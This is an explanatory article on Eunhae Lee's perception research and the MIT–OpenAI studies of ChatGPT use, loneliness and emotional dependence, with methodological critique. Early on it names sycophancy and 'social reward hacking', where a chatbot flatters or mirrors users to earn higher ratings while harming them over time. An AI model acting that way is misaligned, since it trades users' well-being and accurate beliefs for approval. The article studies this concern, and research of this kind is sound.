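# Eunhae Lee on Chatbot Use, Loneliness and Emotional Dependence

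## Eunhae Lee's work and the questions behind the ChatGPT studies

Eunhae Lee is a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who studies how people perceive AI systems and how much they trust them. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at the Media Lab and OpenAI co-wrote two papers on how ChatGPT use relates to loneliness and emotional dependence. In one, they ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 people. In the other, they analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed about 4,000 users.

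OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, and by February 2025 more than 400 million people were using it every week. It talks conversationally and in the first person, and some people come to treat it as company. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe a concern that a chatbot that flatters its users or mirrors their feelings may get better ratings from them while leaving them worse off in the long run. Researchers call this social reward hacking. At the time, there was comparatively little research on how people's well-being and habits change as they keep using such a system.

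Before studying chatbot use and loneliness, Lee worked on a related question: when people believe machine-generated statements about themselves. Lee received a bachelor's degree from Bryn Mawr College in 2015 and later wrote a single thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), for two MIT master's degrees, one in engineering and management and one in electrical engineering and computer science. The thesis supervisors were Manish Raghavan, an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science, and Pattie Maes, a Media Lab professor who later co-authored both ChatGPT papers.

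### Belief in fictitious predictions

The main experiment in the thesis also appeared as a separate paper, *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, with Lee as first author. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people fake predictions about how they would invest money in the future.

The researchers designed the study to hide this. Participants from the paid research platform Prolific first filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality. Then they played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 in virtual money, which they could spread over high-, medium- and low-risk options. The researchers told them that good results would raise their pay, and gave everyone the same "customized" portfolio recommendation. After the game, each participant read three predictions in random order, supposedly from an AI model, astrology and a personality analysis. All three predictions described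 half of the participants (119) as rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the other 119 as impulsive investors who would do worse than average.

In the published examples, almost all the differences between the three texts are in their openings. The astrology version begins with the Moon and Saturn, and the AI version begins with the reader's clicks and likes. Both then give the same conclusion in nearly the same words. Participants rated each text from 1 to 7 on whether it was valid, reliable, useful and personal to them.

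They mostly found the predictions convincing. For the reference group in the statistical model (women with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions), the estimated validity rating was 5.10 for the AI prediction and 0.66 points lower for the astrology one. The personality-based prediction was rated about the same as the AI one.

People who believed one source also tended to believe the others. With other traits held constant, each extra point of belief in the astrology prediction was associated with 0.31 more points of belief in the AI prediction, and each extra point for the personality prediction with 0.46 more. Lee and colleagues read this as a sign of "rational superstition", the philosopher Alexander Wilson's term for a quasi-superstitious faith in technology. That reading may be a bit strong, because the three texts shared most of their wording. Someone who recognized themselves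 in one would probably recognize themselves in all three, whatever they thought of AI or astrology.

The results on paranormal belief are harder to explain that way. Participants answered a questionnaire about things like psychics and unlucky numbers, with scores from 15 to 95. Each extra point was associated with a 0.02-point increase in the perceived validity of the AI prediction. A typical difference between participants was about 20 points, which corresponds to roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point validity scale. A favorable attitude to AI had an association of similar size. People with more interest in their own investing behavior were also more inclined to believe the prediction, while older and more conscientious people were less inclined to. Familiarity with the source of a prediction made no detectable difference to its perceived validity.

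The researchers had expected analytic thinkers to trust the AI prediction more than the other two, but found no evidence of this. The result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, though. The estimate for analytic style was 0.13 points of validity per point of cognitive score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.26. At the top of that range, the effect of a typical difference between participants would be nearly as large as the paranormal-belief result. The estimate also leans towards more belief in the fake AI prediction among analytic people, so it gives little reason to think that careful thinkers would see through it.

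Nobody received an accurate prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have rated a real forecast above a fake one. Participants only rated what they read and never had to act on it. The topic was investing, and belief in a forecast about health or relationships might work differently.

The findings about personality and belief are also associations, which means only that two things go together. People with strong paranormal beliefs may differ from everyone else in other ways, and any of those could be what makes them trust the AI prediction. Random assignment avoids this problem because it makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what was assigned. Lee's experiment randomly assigned participants to get good news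 or bad news, so it can show what effect the type of news had.

### The personal validation effect

The second study in the thesis examines this in the same 238 people. It looks at the personal validation effect, or Barnum effect, in which people rate a vague description as accurate and personal when they think someone wrote it for them, even though it would fit almost anybody. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 with generic personality statements. Later work found that people accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones, and Lee tested whether the same holds for predictions with an AI label.

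Positive predictions scored 36% higher than negative ones on validity, 42% higher on personalization, 27% higher on reliability and 22% higher on usefulness. The gap in validity was 1.37 points on the seven-point scale (5.20 against 3.83), about twice the gap between AI and astrology.

The study had no group with neutral predictions, so the gap could come from praise raising belief, criticism lowering it, or both. The gap was also about the same for astrology and personality as for AI, so it seems to reflect how people take good news about themselves, whether or not it comes from AI.

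Surprisingly, participants who described themselves as more gullible were less swayed by whether the predictions were favorable or unfavorable. Lee suspects this is because people answered the gullibility questionnaire after rating the predictions, and may not have wanted to call themselves gullible just after saying they believed something.

This matters for chatbots because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If people find pleasant statements more accurate, a flattering model will seem more reliable than it is, and Lee warns of a feedback loop between the flattery and users' belief in it. But the participants read each prediction once, as text, and had no conversation with a chatbot. In the thesis, Lee suggests that longer exchanges and speech could strengthen the effect, and proposes studying whether a prediction can change behavior enough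 to make itself come true. The 2025 trial involved weeks of conversation, some of it by voice, but it measured well-being and did not test belief.

### The two ChatGPT papers

The Media Lab led one of the two papers and OpenAI led the other. The trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the full account of the experiment. It lists the seven Media Lab authors first and the four OpenAI authors last, with Cathy Mengying Fang as first author and Lee as fourth. The companion paper, on ChatGPT conversations and surveys, reverses the order. Its footnotes name the OpenAI researchers as primary authors, with Jason Phang as the contact, and the Media Lab researchers, including Lee, as contributing authors. MIT Media Lab's project page, *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, presents both papers as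 joint work of OpenAI and Fluid Interfaces, the Media Lab group that Lee thanked in the thesis for its resources.

OpenAI also removed personal data from the trial material before passing it to MIT. The author lists do not show which parts of either study Lee worked on, and the findings are the whole group's work.

Phang and colleagues present the two studies as complementary. The platform analysis covers people using ChatGPT as they normally would, without assigning them to conditions. If heavy users turn out to be more attached to the chatbot, the use may have produced the attachment, the attachment may have produced the use, or something else, such as a breakup, may have produced both. The trial is somewhat less realistic but more controlled, because participants were randomly assigned a form of the chatbot and a kind of conversation to have with it.

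The researchers did not randomize how long participants talked to the chatbot. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they liked, so any link between long use and loneliness is an association, even within the randomized trial. This is easy to miss because results from a randomized trial sound causal even when they concern something that was not randomized.

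### The four outcomes

Both papers break emotional well-being down into the same four outcomes. In the trial, participants reported on all four by questionnaire.

| Outcome | What it captures | Score | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The feeling of being isolated | 1 to 4, eight-item UCLA scale | Someone sits at a family dinner and feels that nobody there knows them |
| Socialization | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5, six-item Lubben scale | Someone hears from a sister and two friends in a typical month |
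| Emotional dependence | A need for the chatbot, and distress when separated from it | 1 to 5 | Someone is upset for the whole evening because the service is down |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life | 1 to 5 | Someone keeps chatting until three in the morning and misses work |

A higher score is worse on three of these scales but better on socialization. The scales also have different ranges, so a change of a tenth of a point does not mean the same on each.

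A person can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot without showing problematic use, and the reverse is also possible. Someone might spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot and be miserable without it, while someone else might be unable to stop asking it trivia questions but feel no attachment to it. The questionnaire for emotional dependence goes back to research on affective dependence in human relationships, while the one for problematic use comes from a 2024 study of ChatGPT users. Applying the first to software assumes that needing a chatbot is enough like needing a person for similar questions to work, which is plausible but not obvious.

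The distinction between loneliness and socialization matters most for interpreting the results. Fang and colleagues treat loneliness as a subjective feeling and isolation as an actual lack of contact. People can feel lonely even if they see friends every day, or have little company and not mind. A chatbot could plausibly improve one and worsen the other. If someone talked to ChatGPT every evening instead of phoning a friend and felt less lonely, their loneliness score would improve while their socialization score fell, and a single combined measure might show no change.

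## The four-week randomized trial of ChatGPT use

### Design and participants

Fang and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The text group used ordinary ChatGPT and could only type. The two voice groups could only speak, and the researchers gave the model different instructions for each. The instructions made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice more expressive and emotionally responsive. They changed the chatbot's words as well as its sound, so tone alone would not explain a difference between the two voice groups.

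The trial also randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of conversation. Some could talk about anything they liked. Others received a new personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for, to resemble conversations with a companion chatbot. The rest received a daily non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, which is closer to how people use a general assistant. Combined with the three modalities, this made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each by the end.

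The researchers preregistered their questions, recording them in advance so that they could not choose them to suit the results. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. Their average age was about 40, and slightly more than half were women. Nearly half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but about 70% had never used its voice mode, and a similar share had never tried a companion chatbot such as Replika.

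Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required. Over the four weeks, that was about two and a half hours. Individual daily averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, with most people near the bottom of that range.

Daily time spent with the chatbot also differed between conditions. People in the text group averaged 4.35 minutes, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Daily use was longer for open-ended conversations (6.02 minutes) than for personal (5.12) or non-personal ones (4.92). These differences matter a lot for interpreting the results.

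### The March results

In the March version, Fang and colleagues reported that participants as a whole ended the month very slightly less lonely and less social, with coefficients of −0.02 for both changes. The researchers cautioned that holidays or the season could account for these changes, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

The researchers compared the conditions using a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The outcome was each person's score in week four, and the factors held constant were their initial score, age, gender and daily duration of use. The table gives the estimated differences in points on each scale. A dash means that the main text reports no significant difference, meaning none larger than chance would usually produce.

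| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialization | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal against open-ended conversation | 0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Longer daily duration | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time each day, voice users appeared to do better than text users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. People who used ChatGPT for longer scored worse on all four outcomes.

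The researchers standardized daily duration, so one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, rather than one minute. If two people have the same initial dependence score and the same conditions, but one has average daily duration and the other is one standard deviation above it, the model predicts that the heavier user will finish 0.10 points higher in emotional dependence. The mean after the first week was 1.45 on the five-point scale, so the lighter user might finish at 1.45 and the heavier user at 1.55, both close to the bottom of the scale.

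The estimated difference in loneliness is even smaller, at 0.03 points. Changing one answer by one step on the eight-item questionnaire moves a person's average score by 0.125 points, about four times as much. Participants' loneliness at the end of the trial depended mostly on how lonely they had been at the start. A person who started one point lonelier than someone else finished about 0.88 points lonelier.

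Fang and colleagues then checked whether the link between duration of use and outcomes differed between conditions. The apparent advantages of voice faded among people who used it longer. With longer use, people with the neutral voice had lower socialization and more problematic use than people with text. Longer use went with a larger rise in dependence in non-personal conversations than in open-ended ones, but a smaller drop in socialization. In the March abstract, the researchers combined these findings into a fairly complicated account in which voice helped at first but lost its benefits at high usage.

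### The October revision

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped that account in the version of 2 October 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. People with more trust in the chatbot, or more social attraction to it (roughly, being able to imagine it as a friend), tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. The word "Extended" in the title is the easiest way to tell this version from the March one.

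A likely reason for the difference is that the March analysis held daily duration constant. Adjusting for something like age usually makes a comparison fairer, but adjusting for duration can distort it, because participants chose their daily duration after the researchers had assigned them a modality, and the modality influenced the choice.

Suppose modality has no effect on loneliness. Half of the people in each group have a hard month, which makes them lonelier and also makes them chat more. In the text group, those having a hard month chat for five minutes a day and the others for three. People chat longer by voice, so in the voice group those having a hard month chat for seven minutes a day and the others for five. Among people who chat for exactly five minutes a day, all the text users are having a hard month and none of the voice users are. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that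 voice protects people from loneliness.

Controlling for initial loneliness would not fix this, because the hard month began after the first questionnaire. The error in the example favors voice, as the March results did.

Holding duration constant can also hide a real effect. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, and the extra talking makes them more dependent, then that dependence is part of the voice's effect. A model that compares only people with equal duration leaves it out. Someone deciding whether to give a chatbot an engaging voice would want to know the total effect, which means comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them.

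This explanation fits the numbers but may not be the researchers' own, because the October abstract gives no reason for the change of conclusion. A stricter significance test might also have contributed. The March analysis compared four conditions with a reference group on four outcomes, which gives 16 chances of a false positive. A common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. On the March figures, none of the three loneliness differences between conditions would meet that threshold. Both voice results on dependence would meet it easily, so such a correction alone would not produce the October conclusion.

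"No significant effect" also means only that the researchers could not distinguish any difference between the conditions from chance, so the conditions may still have had some effect. But the March estimates were so small that the practical conclusion is nearly the same whichever version is right. Over four weeks of light use, the choice between text and voice made little difference to how people felt.

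In the companion paper, Phang and colleagues still list the March result, better well-being with voice "when controlling for usage duration", among their main findings. A reader who sees only that paper won't learn about the revision.

### Whether heavy use causes loneliness

The link between longer use and worse outcomes appears in both versions. It could also arise because lonely people use chatbots more, and the regression accounts for a good part of this by comparing people with the same initial score. But eight questions give only a rough measure of loneliness, so two people can both score 2.2 when one is lonelier than the other. If the lonelier one chats more and scores higher at the end, the difference will look like an effect of chatting.

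The researchers first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the analysis misses any attachment that formed in the first few days.

Two correlations from the trial help address whether socializing less leads to more ChatGPT use or the reverse. Less social participants used ChatGPT slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. Longer use was also associated with a decline in socialization, with a correlation of −0.217, or about 5% of the variation.

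The first correlation is much weaker than the second, so it's hard to attribute the whole decline to unsociable people being drawn to the chatbot. This is modest evidence for a causal effect. But the causation behind the second correlation could easily run the other way, because people who saw less of their friends that month may have had more time to chat with ChatGPT.

The chatbot is unlikely to have crowded out human company, because people spent so little time with it. Even the heaviest user spent less than half an hour a day, and most people spent only a few minutes. Emotional dependence may be different, since a few minutes a day could be enough to form an attachment. It is also the outcome with the largest estimate for daily duration.

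MIT Media Lab's summary of the March findings, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes the associations with daily use and personal factors as correlations that future research should follow up, not as causal links.

A separate, longer study suggests that chatbot use and loneliness may influence each other. It surveyed 2,149 people over 12 months, and at any given time between 26% and 30% of them used chatbots for social purposes. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards, but this second pattern did not hold for a broader measure of social connection.

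The order of events makes this better evidence than a single survey. Participants also answered questions about relocations, breakups and other upheavals, which could otherwise have explained both the isolation and the chatbot use. But nobody assigned them to use chatbots, and smaller changes in their lives could still have affected both.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, who also worked on the trial, separately surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use all helped predict loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. This single survey covered people who had already chosen companion chatbots, so it can't rule out an effect on newcomers. It suggests that hours of use may be a poor way to identify people in trouble.

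A direct test would randomly assign how long people use the chatbot, for instance five minutes a day for some and an hour for others. But people who chat for an hour because a researcher told them to may not respond like people who do so because they can't stop.

### Dropout, questionnaires and the missing comparison group

Dropout could be a serious problem because the final analysis leaves out 1,558 of the people who enrolled, or 61%. Groups that were similar at the start can become different if people leave them for different reasons. Perhaps people who disliked talking aloud quit the voice groups, while people who found the topics dull quit the non-personal groups. The remaining participants would then differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's effects. Those who stayed for all 28 days may also be more patient or more interested in chatbots than the typical user.

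All four outcomes come from questionnaires. That is unavoidable for loneliness, but it's a weakness for socialization, because participants had to recall how much contact they had with family and friends, and someone in a low mood might remember less of it. Participants also knew they were in a study of chatbot use, which could have affected how readily they admitted to needing a chatbot.

The trial lasted only four weeks, and a habit of chatbot use may take months to form. It therefore provides little evidence about someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for a year.

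The trial's most important gap is that it had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare forms of ChatGPT but can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Experiments by other researchers, described below, are more useful on this point.

### Experiments by other groups

Earlier work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues had found that people felt less lonely in the short term after talking to an AI companion. This is compatible with a month of chatbot use making no lasting difference, since a pleasant conversation can improve someone's evening without changing how connected they feel in general.

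*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with a companion chatbot or playing word games, a neutral activity. The chatbot group's conversations added up to about three and a half hours, an hour more than the average participant had in the ChatGPT trial. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But with fewer than about a hundred people in each group, the study could have missed an effect as small as those in the March table.

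In another experiment, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a human being. Their paper, *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...*, followed 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have few friends nearby. For two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen first-year student, texted a chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

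The researchers instructed the chatbot, named Sam, to listen actively, validate emotions and express care without judging, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, so the human partners' better results did not come from much more messaging.

Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the lead author says the researchers had thought talking to AI might help as much as texting a random fellow student.

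The chatbot did help with mood. The newsletter writer Lila Metko reports that both texting groups ended with less negative mood than the journal group. After the study, students could keep using their chat rooms for another week, and the share who did so was more than twice as high among those with a human partner. Part of the explanation may be that a fellow student on the same campus can become a friend they meet in person, while a chatbot can't. This difference also means that the experiment did not compare two otherwise identical conversations.

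A randomized trial of 120 college students with severe loneliness had the opposite result. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness study finds* reports that the half who used Replika according to a detailed plan were less lonely than the control group after one, three and five months. These students started out much lonelier than the average participant in the ChatGPT trial, so they had more room to improve. The plan also had the Replika users regularly share their emotional states, complete psychological assessments and get help with their studies, which may explain some of the benefit.

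## What ChatGPT conversations and user surveys showed

Participants in the trial used ChatGPT because researchers paid them to, and most used it for only a few minutes a day. Phang and colleagues analyzed conversations on ChatGPT to find out how people behave when they use it for their own reasons. The OpenAI authors built the tools and did this analysis, and they consulted the MIT authors about the questions for an accompanying survey.

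### How the classifiers work

The researchers used a language model to answer 25 fixed questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was looking for emotional support, and no human read the conversations. Each question, together with its instructions, is a classifier, and the researchers named the set EmoClassifiersV1.

Five broad classifiers each check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty check for specific affective cues, twelve in the user's messages, six in the chatbot's and two in an exchange between them. Each specific classifier is linked to one or more broad ones and runs only if at least one of those returns a "yes". Otherwise the system records a "no" for it. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations with ChatGPT have little emotional content.

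If a user describes a lonely weekend and ChatGPT replies, "I'm sorry, honey," the loneliness classifier detects loneliness. If it is linked to the pet-name classifier, the system then uses a model to check whether the chatbot used a pet name such as "honey", "sweetie" or "baby". The possible results are yes, no and unsure. A yes marks the whole conversation as containing a pet name. A user with 3 such conversations out of 60 has a pet-name score of 5%.

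This classifier covers only what the chatbot writes or says. A user who calls ChatGPT "honey" doesn't trigger it, so a high score partly reflects the model's behavior.

The model can also get the answer wrong, for example by taking a joke literally. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of example conversations, and they treat the results as rough descriptions of how groups of people talk. Because of the two-step design, if a cheerful conversation full of pet names triggers none of the linked broad classifiers, the system records no pet names. For voice conversations, the classifiers work from a transcript, which loses the speaker's tone.

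Long conversations are also more likely to be marked by mistake. In the trial data, the specific classifiers checked each message or exchange separately, and a single positive result marked the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly mark about 10% of conversations with ten messages, but 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could look more emotional than they are.

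Phang and colleagues tested for this with an adjusted score, the chance that a random sample of messages from a conversation would include at least one flagged message. If a conversation has 40 messages, one of them is flagged and the sample size is 10, the conversation scores 0.25 instead of 1. With this adjustment, the heaviest users in the trial scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same. For the platform data, the researchers asked each question once about the whole conversation, so errors don't accumulate message by message in the same way, although a longer conversation still gives the model more text to misclassify.

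### Power users and ordinary voice users

The platform study began in late 2024 and focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model both receives and produces speech. The researchers expected real-time conversation to encourage more emotional use than typing.

The researchers compared power users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a control group, a random sample of people who used the same mode. Power users were those who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the researchers followed their conversations from then until the study ended. People who only typed to ChatGPT were in neither group, so the controls represent ordinary voice users, not ChatGPT users in general. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

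Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users, and the pet-name classifier more than twice as often. The researchers then looked more closely at the roughly 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most of them triggered most classifiers very rarely, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

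An average would hide how concentrated these cues are in a few people. If 98 out of 100 people never show a particular cue and two show it in 60% of their conversations, the average is 1.2%, which looks as if everyone shows it occasionally. But the researchers ranked people separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for seeking support may not be the same people as the top tenth for pet names.

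Users who had written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond, triggered the classifiers about as often as users who had not, so people who triggered them had not necessarily set ChatGPT up as a companion.

### The survey

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website offered both groups an 11-question survey. The researchers received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. Ten of the questions asked how far people agreed with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". The last asked whether using ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people.

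The two groups' survey answers were much more similar than their conversations might suggest. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend or preferred it to face-to-face conversation. Control users said they enjoyed casual conversation with it slightly more than power users did.

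People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, and those who ignored it may feel differently about ChatGPT. Someone strongly attached to ChatGPT might be keen to answer or too embarrassed to, so it's hard to say which way this would bias the results. The survey also appeared only on the website, so it would have missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones. They may well include some of the heaviest voice users, because Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

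Among the roughly 400 survey respondents who held most of their conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. They also more often expressed affection, attributed human qualities to the chatbot and sought support. This agreement between users' own answers and a language model's classifications is a useful check on the classifiers. It is weak evidence about well-being, since someone can call ChatGPT a friend and be content.

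### Changes over three months

The researchers also tested whether people became more emotional with ChatGPT the longer they used it. They included only power users with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of that group. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the share of conversations that triggered the classifier each day and fitted a straight line through the daily shares. An upward slope means that the cue it detects became more common.

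Most of the lines were flat or sloped down. A small group sloped up as those users' conversations grew more emotional, but this was not typical even among very heavy users.

People entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which may explain some of the downward slopes. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours during a bad week will probably have calmer weeks afterward, whatever the chatbot does. The researchers also started following heavy users only after they had become heavy users, so the study can't show how they got to that point. Some of the upward slopes would appear by chance, given thousands of people and only a few weeks of data for many of them. Phang and colleagues also had no information about events in users' lives, so they could not tell whether a real increase came from the chatbot's behavior or from something like a bereavement.

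### Why voice looked more emotional on the platform than in the trial

Before the main platform study, the researchers ran the classifiers on a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. Conversations in the older Standard Voice Mode, which turns speech into text and reads the reply aloud, were flagged slightly more often than those in Advanced Voice Mode, possibly because people were not yet used to the newer version.

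The trial, where the researchers assigned the modality, doesn't support taking these figures to mean that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. Across its 31,857 conversations, text was the most emotional modality overall. The chatbot showed more affective cues in text than in either voice condition, and text users more often shared problems, sought support and tried to relieve their loneliness. They also disclosed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking, especially with other people around.

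Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact choose voice on the platform, a choice the trial removed. Another trial result fits this reading: participants who were lonelier at the start showed more affective cues in their conversations, so some of the emotional use came from how they already felt.

Their explanation is probably broadly right, but the selection may have as much to do with tasks as with people. Suppose someone has 40 text conversations in a month, mostly about work, and 8 voice conversations. If two of each are emotional, the rate is five times higher for voice (25%) than for text (5%), even though this person turns to both equally often for comfort. People use text for a lot of coding and drafting, which lowers the share of text conversations on the platform that are emotional. In the trial, two-thirds of participants had assigned topics, which were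 the same whatever their modality, and this removed much of that difference.

The trial comparison also has problems. Most participants had never used voice mode and may have felt awkward confiding in it. The platform also let people in the voice groups type, which would blur any difference between voice and text. The size of text's lead in affective cues depends on how they are counted. When Phang and colleagues counted by conversation, text clearly led in the chatbot's cues, but results for users' cues were mixed. Text's lead in users' cues is clearer in the trial paper, which counted by message. People often put several questions into one typed message but spread them over several spoken ones, so a typed message has more room for an affective cue. The safest conclusion is that voice did not make people more emotional in the trial, which is enough to undercut a causal reading of the platform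 figures.

### How the chatbot replied in each modality

The team used another set of classifiers to examine how supportive the chatbot was in the trial. On average, 47% of its messages were empathetic in the text condition, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. The neutral voice's low figure is unsurprising, because the model was instructed to keep emotions in check. It is more surprising that ordinary text ChatGPT, with no special personality, was slightly more empathetic than a voice designed to be warm. Longer written replies may partly explain this, since they have more room for a sympathetic sentence. The text figure varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

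Text ChatGPT also reminded users of the value of human connection in 23% of its messages, more often than either voice. The engaging voice more often ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space, in 14% of messages compared with 3% for text. The researchers suggest that a voice chatbot may cut people off before they finish a thought. If so, the problem may come more from the timing of speech than from the personality they gave the model.

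The engaging voice showed more affective cues than the neutral voice, but users expressed their feelings about equally to both. Designers therefore can't assume that a warmer chatbot will make users more emotional, at least over four weeks of light use.

How long people talked mattered more. Participants who used ChatGPT longest had the most affective cues in their conversations, and Phang and colleagues found no better predictor of emotional engagement than duration. Among participants who could choose their own topics, small talk took up a larger share of conversations as use increased. This matches the platform result that heavy users are more emotional, but here too participants chose how long to talk.

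These conversation counts don't depend on the regression that changed between the March and October versions, but the companion paper's statements about voice and well-being do, because they rest on the March results. In the October version, there was no detectable difference in how people felt after using text or the neutral voice, despite the large gap in empathy between the two.

### Later surveys and panel studies

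The platform data record what people did but not how lonely they were, and they cover only a few months. Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so they can measure loneliness over longer periods, but they don't directly record what people did. In their twelve-month survey of 2,149 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) found that emotional isolation and social chatbot use each predicted the other.

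Folk told 404 Media that both links were small and similar in size, and he warned against calling the result a "spiral". PsyPost reports that breakups predicted lower social connection but not more chatbot use, which makes them a less likely alternative explanation for the links.

Chatbot use predicted isolation on only one of two measures, a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that the broader measure, social connection, is closer to a stable part of how people see themselves, so it should change less. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, and a result on one of two measures could also be due to chance. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys (979 did), and people whose lives became more difficult may have been more likely to drop out.

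In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) also linked longer sessions to loneliness, but only indirectly, through problematic use. People with longer sessions tended to have more problematic use, and people with more problematic use tended to be lonelier. With problematic use held constant, session length explained little of the remaining variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly correlated with loneliness.

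Someone who chats for two hours because they enjoy it may be no lonelier than someone who chats for ten minutes, but someone who chats that long because they can't stop probably is. Loneliness could as easily cause problematic use as result from it. Only 12% of these users said they first tried a companion chatbot for companionship, compared with 31% who were curious about the technology. Liu and colleagues sorted the users into seven profiles and found that people with similar habits could fare very differently, with some gaining social confidence and others at risk of withdrawing further.

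An experiment with 12,365 French adults offers better evidence on cause. Researchers asked half of them to have personal conversations with a chatbot over 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

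The experiment had the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. It had enough participants to detect even a very small difference, so the harm to a typical person may be slight. Because the researchers told people to have personal conversations, the result may not apply to someone who mostly asks ChatGPT for recipes.

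## What the authors recommend for chatbot design, and the response

In the March version, Fang and colleagues also suggested that developers respond to the results by building chatbots that can handle emotional conversations without encouraging dependence. As a person's use grows, the chatbot would keep more emotional distance and do more to encourage contact with other people. Developers would pay particular attention to vulnerable users and test how their models affect outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. The authors also want AI education to cover emotional effects.

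The proposals are fairly tentative. In the abstract, the authors call for research on whether a chatbot that handles emotions without fostering dependence would improve well-being.

### Four interaction patterns

The authors also describe four patterns of interaction, each combining traits of the user and the conversation with two of the trial's outcomes.

| Pattern | User and conversation | Outcomes |
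|---|---|---|
| Socially vulnerable | A strong tendency to become attached to people, and emotionally intimate conversations | More loneliness, less socialization |
| Technology-dependent | High trust in the chatbot, and mostly practical conversations | More emotional dependence and problematic use |
| Dispassionate | Little emotion from the user or the chatbot | Less loneliness, more socialization |
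| Casual | Relaxed conversation, including personal topics | Less emotional dependence and problematic use |

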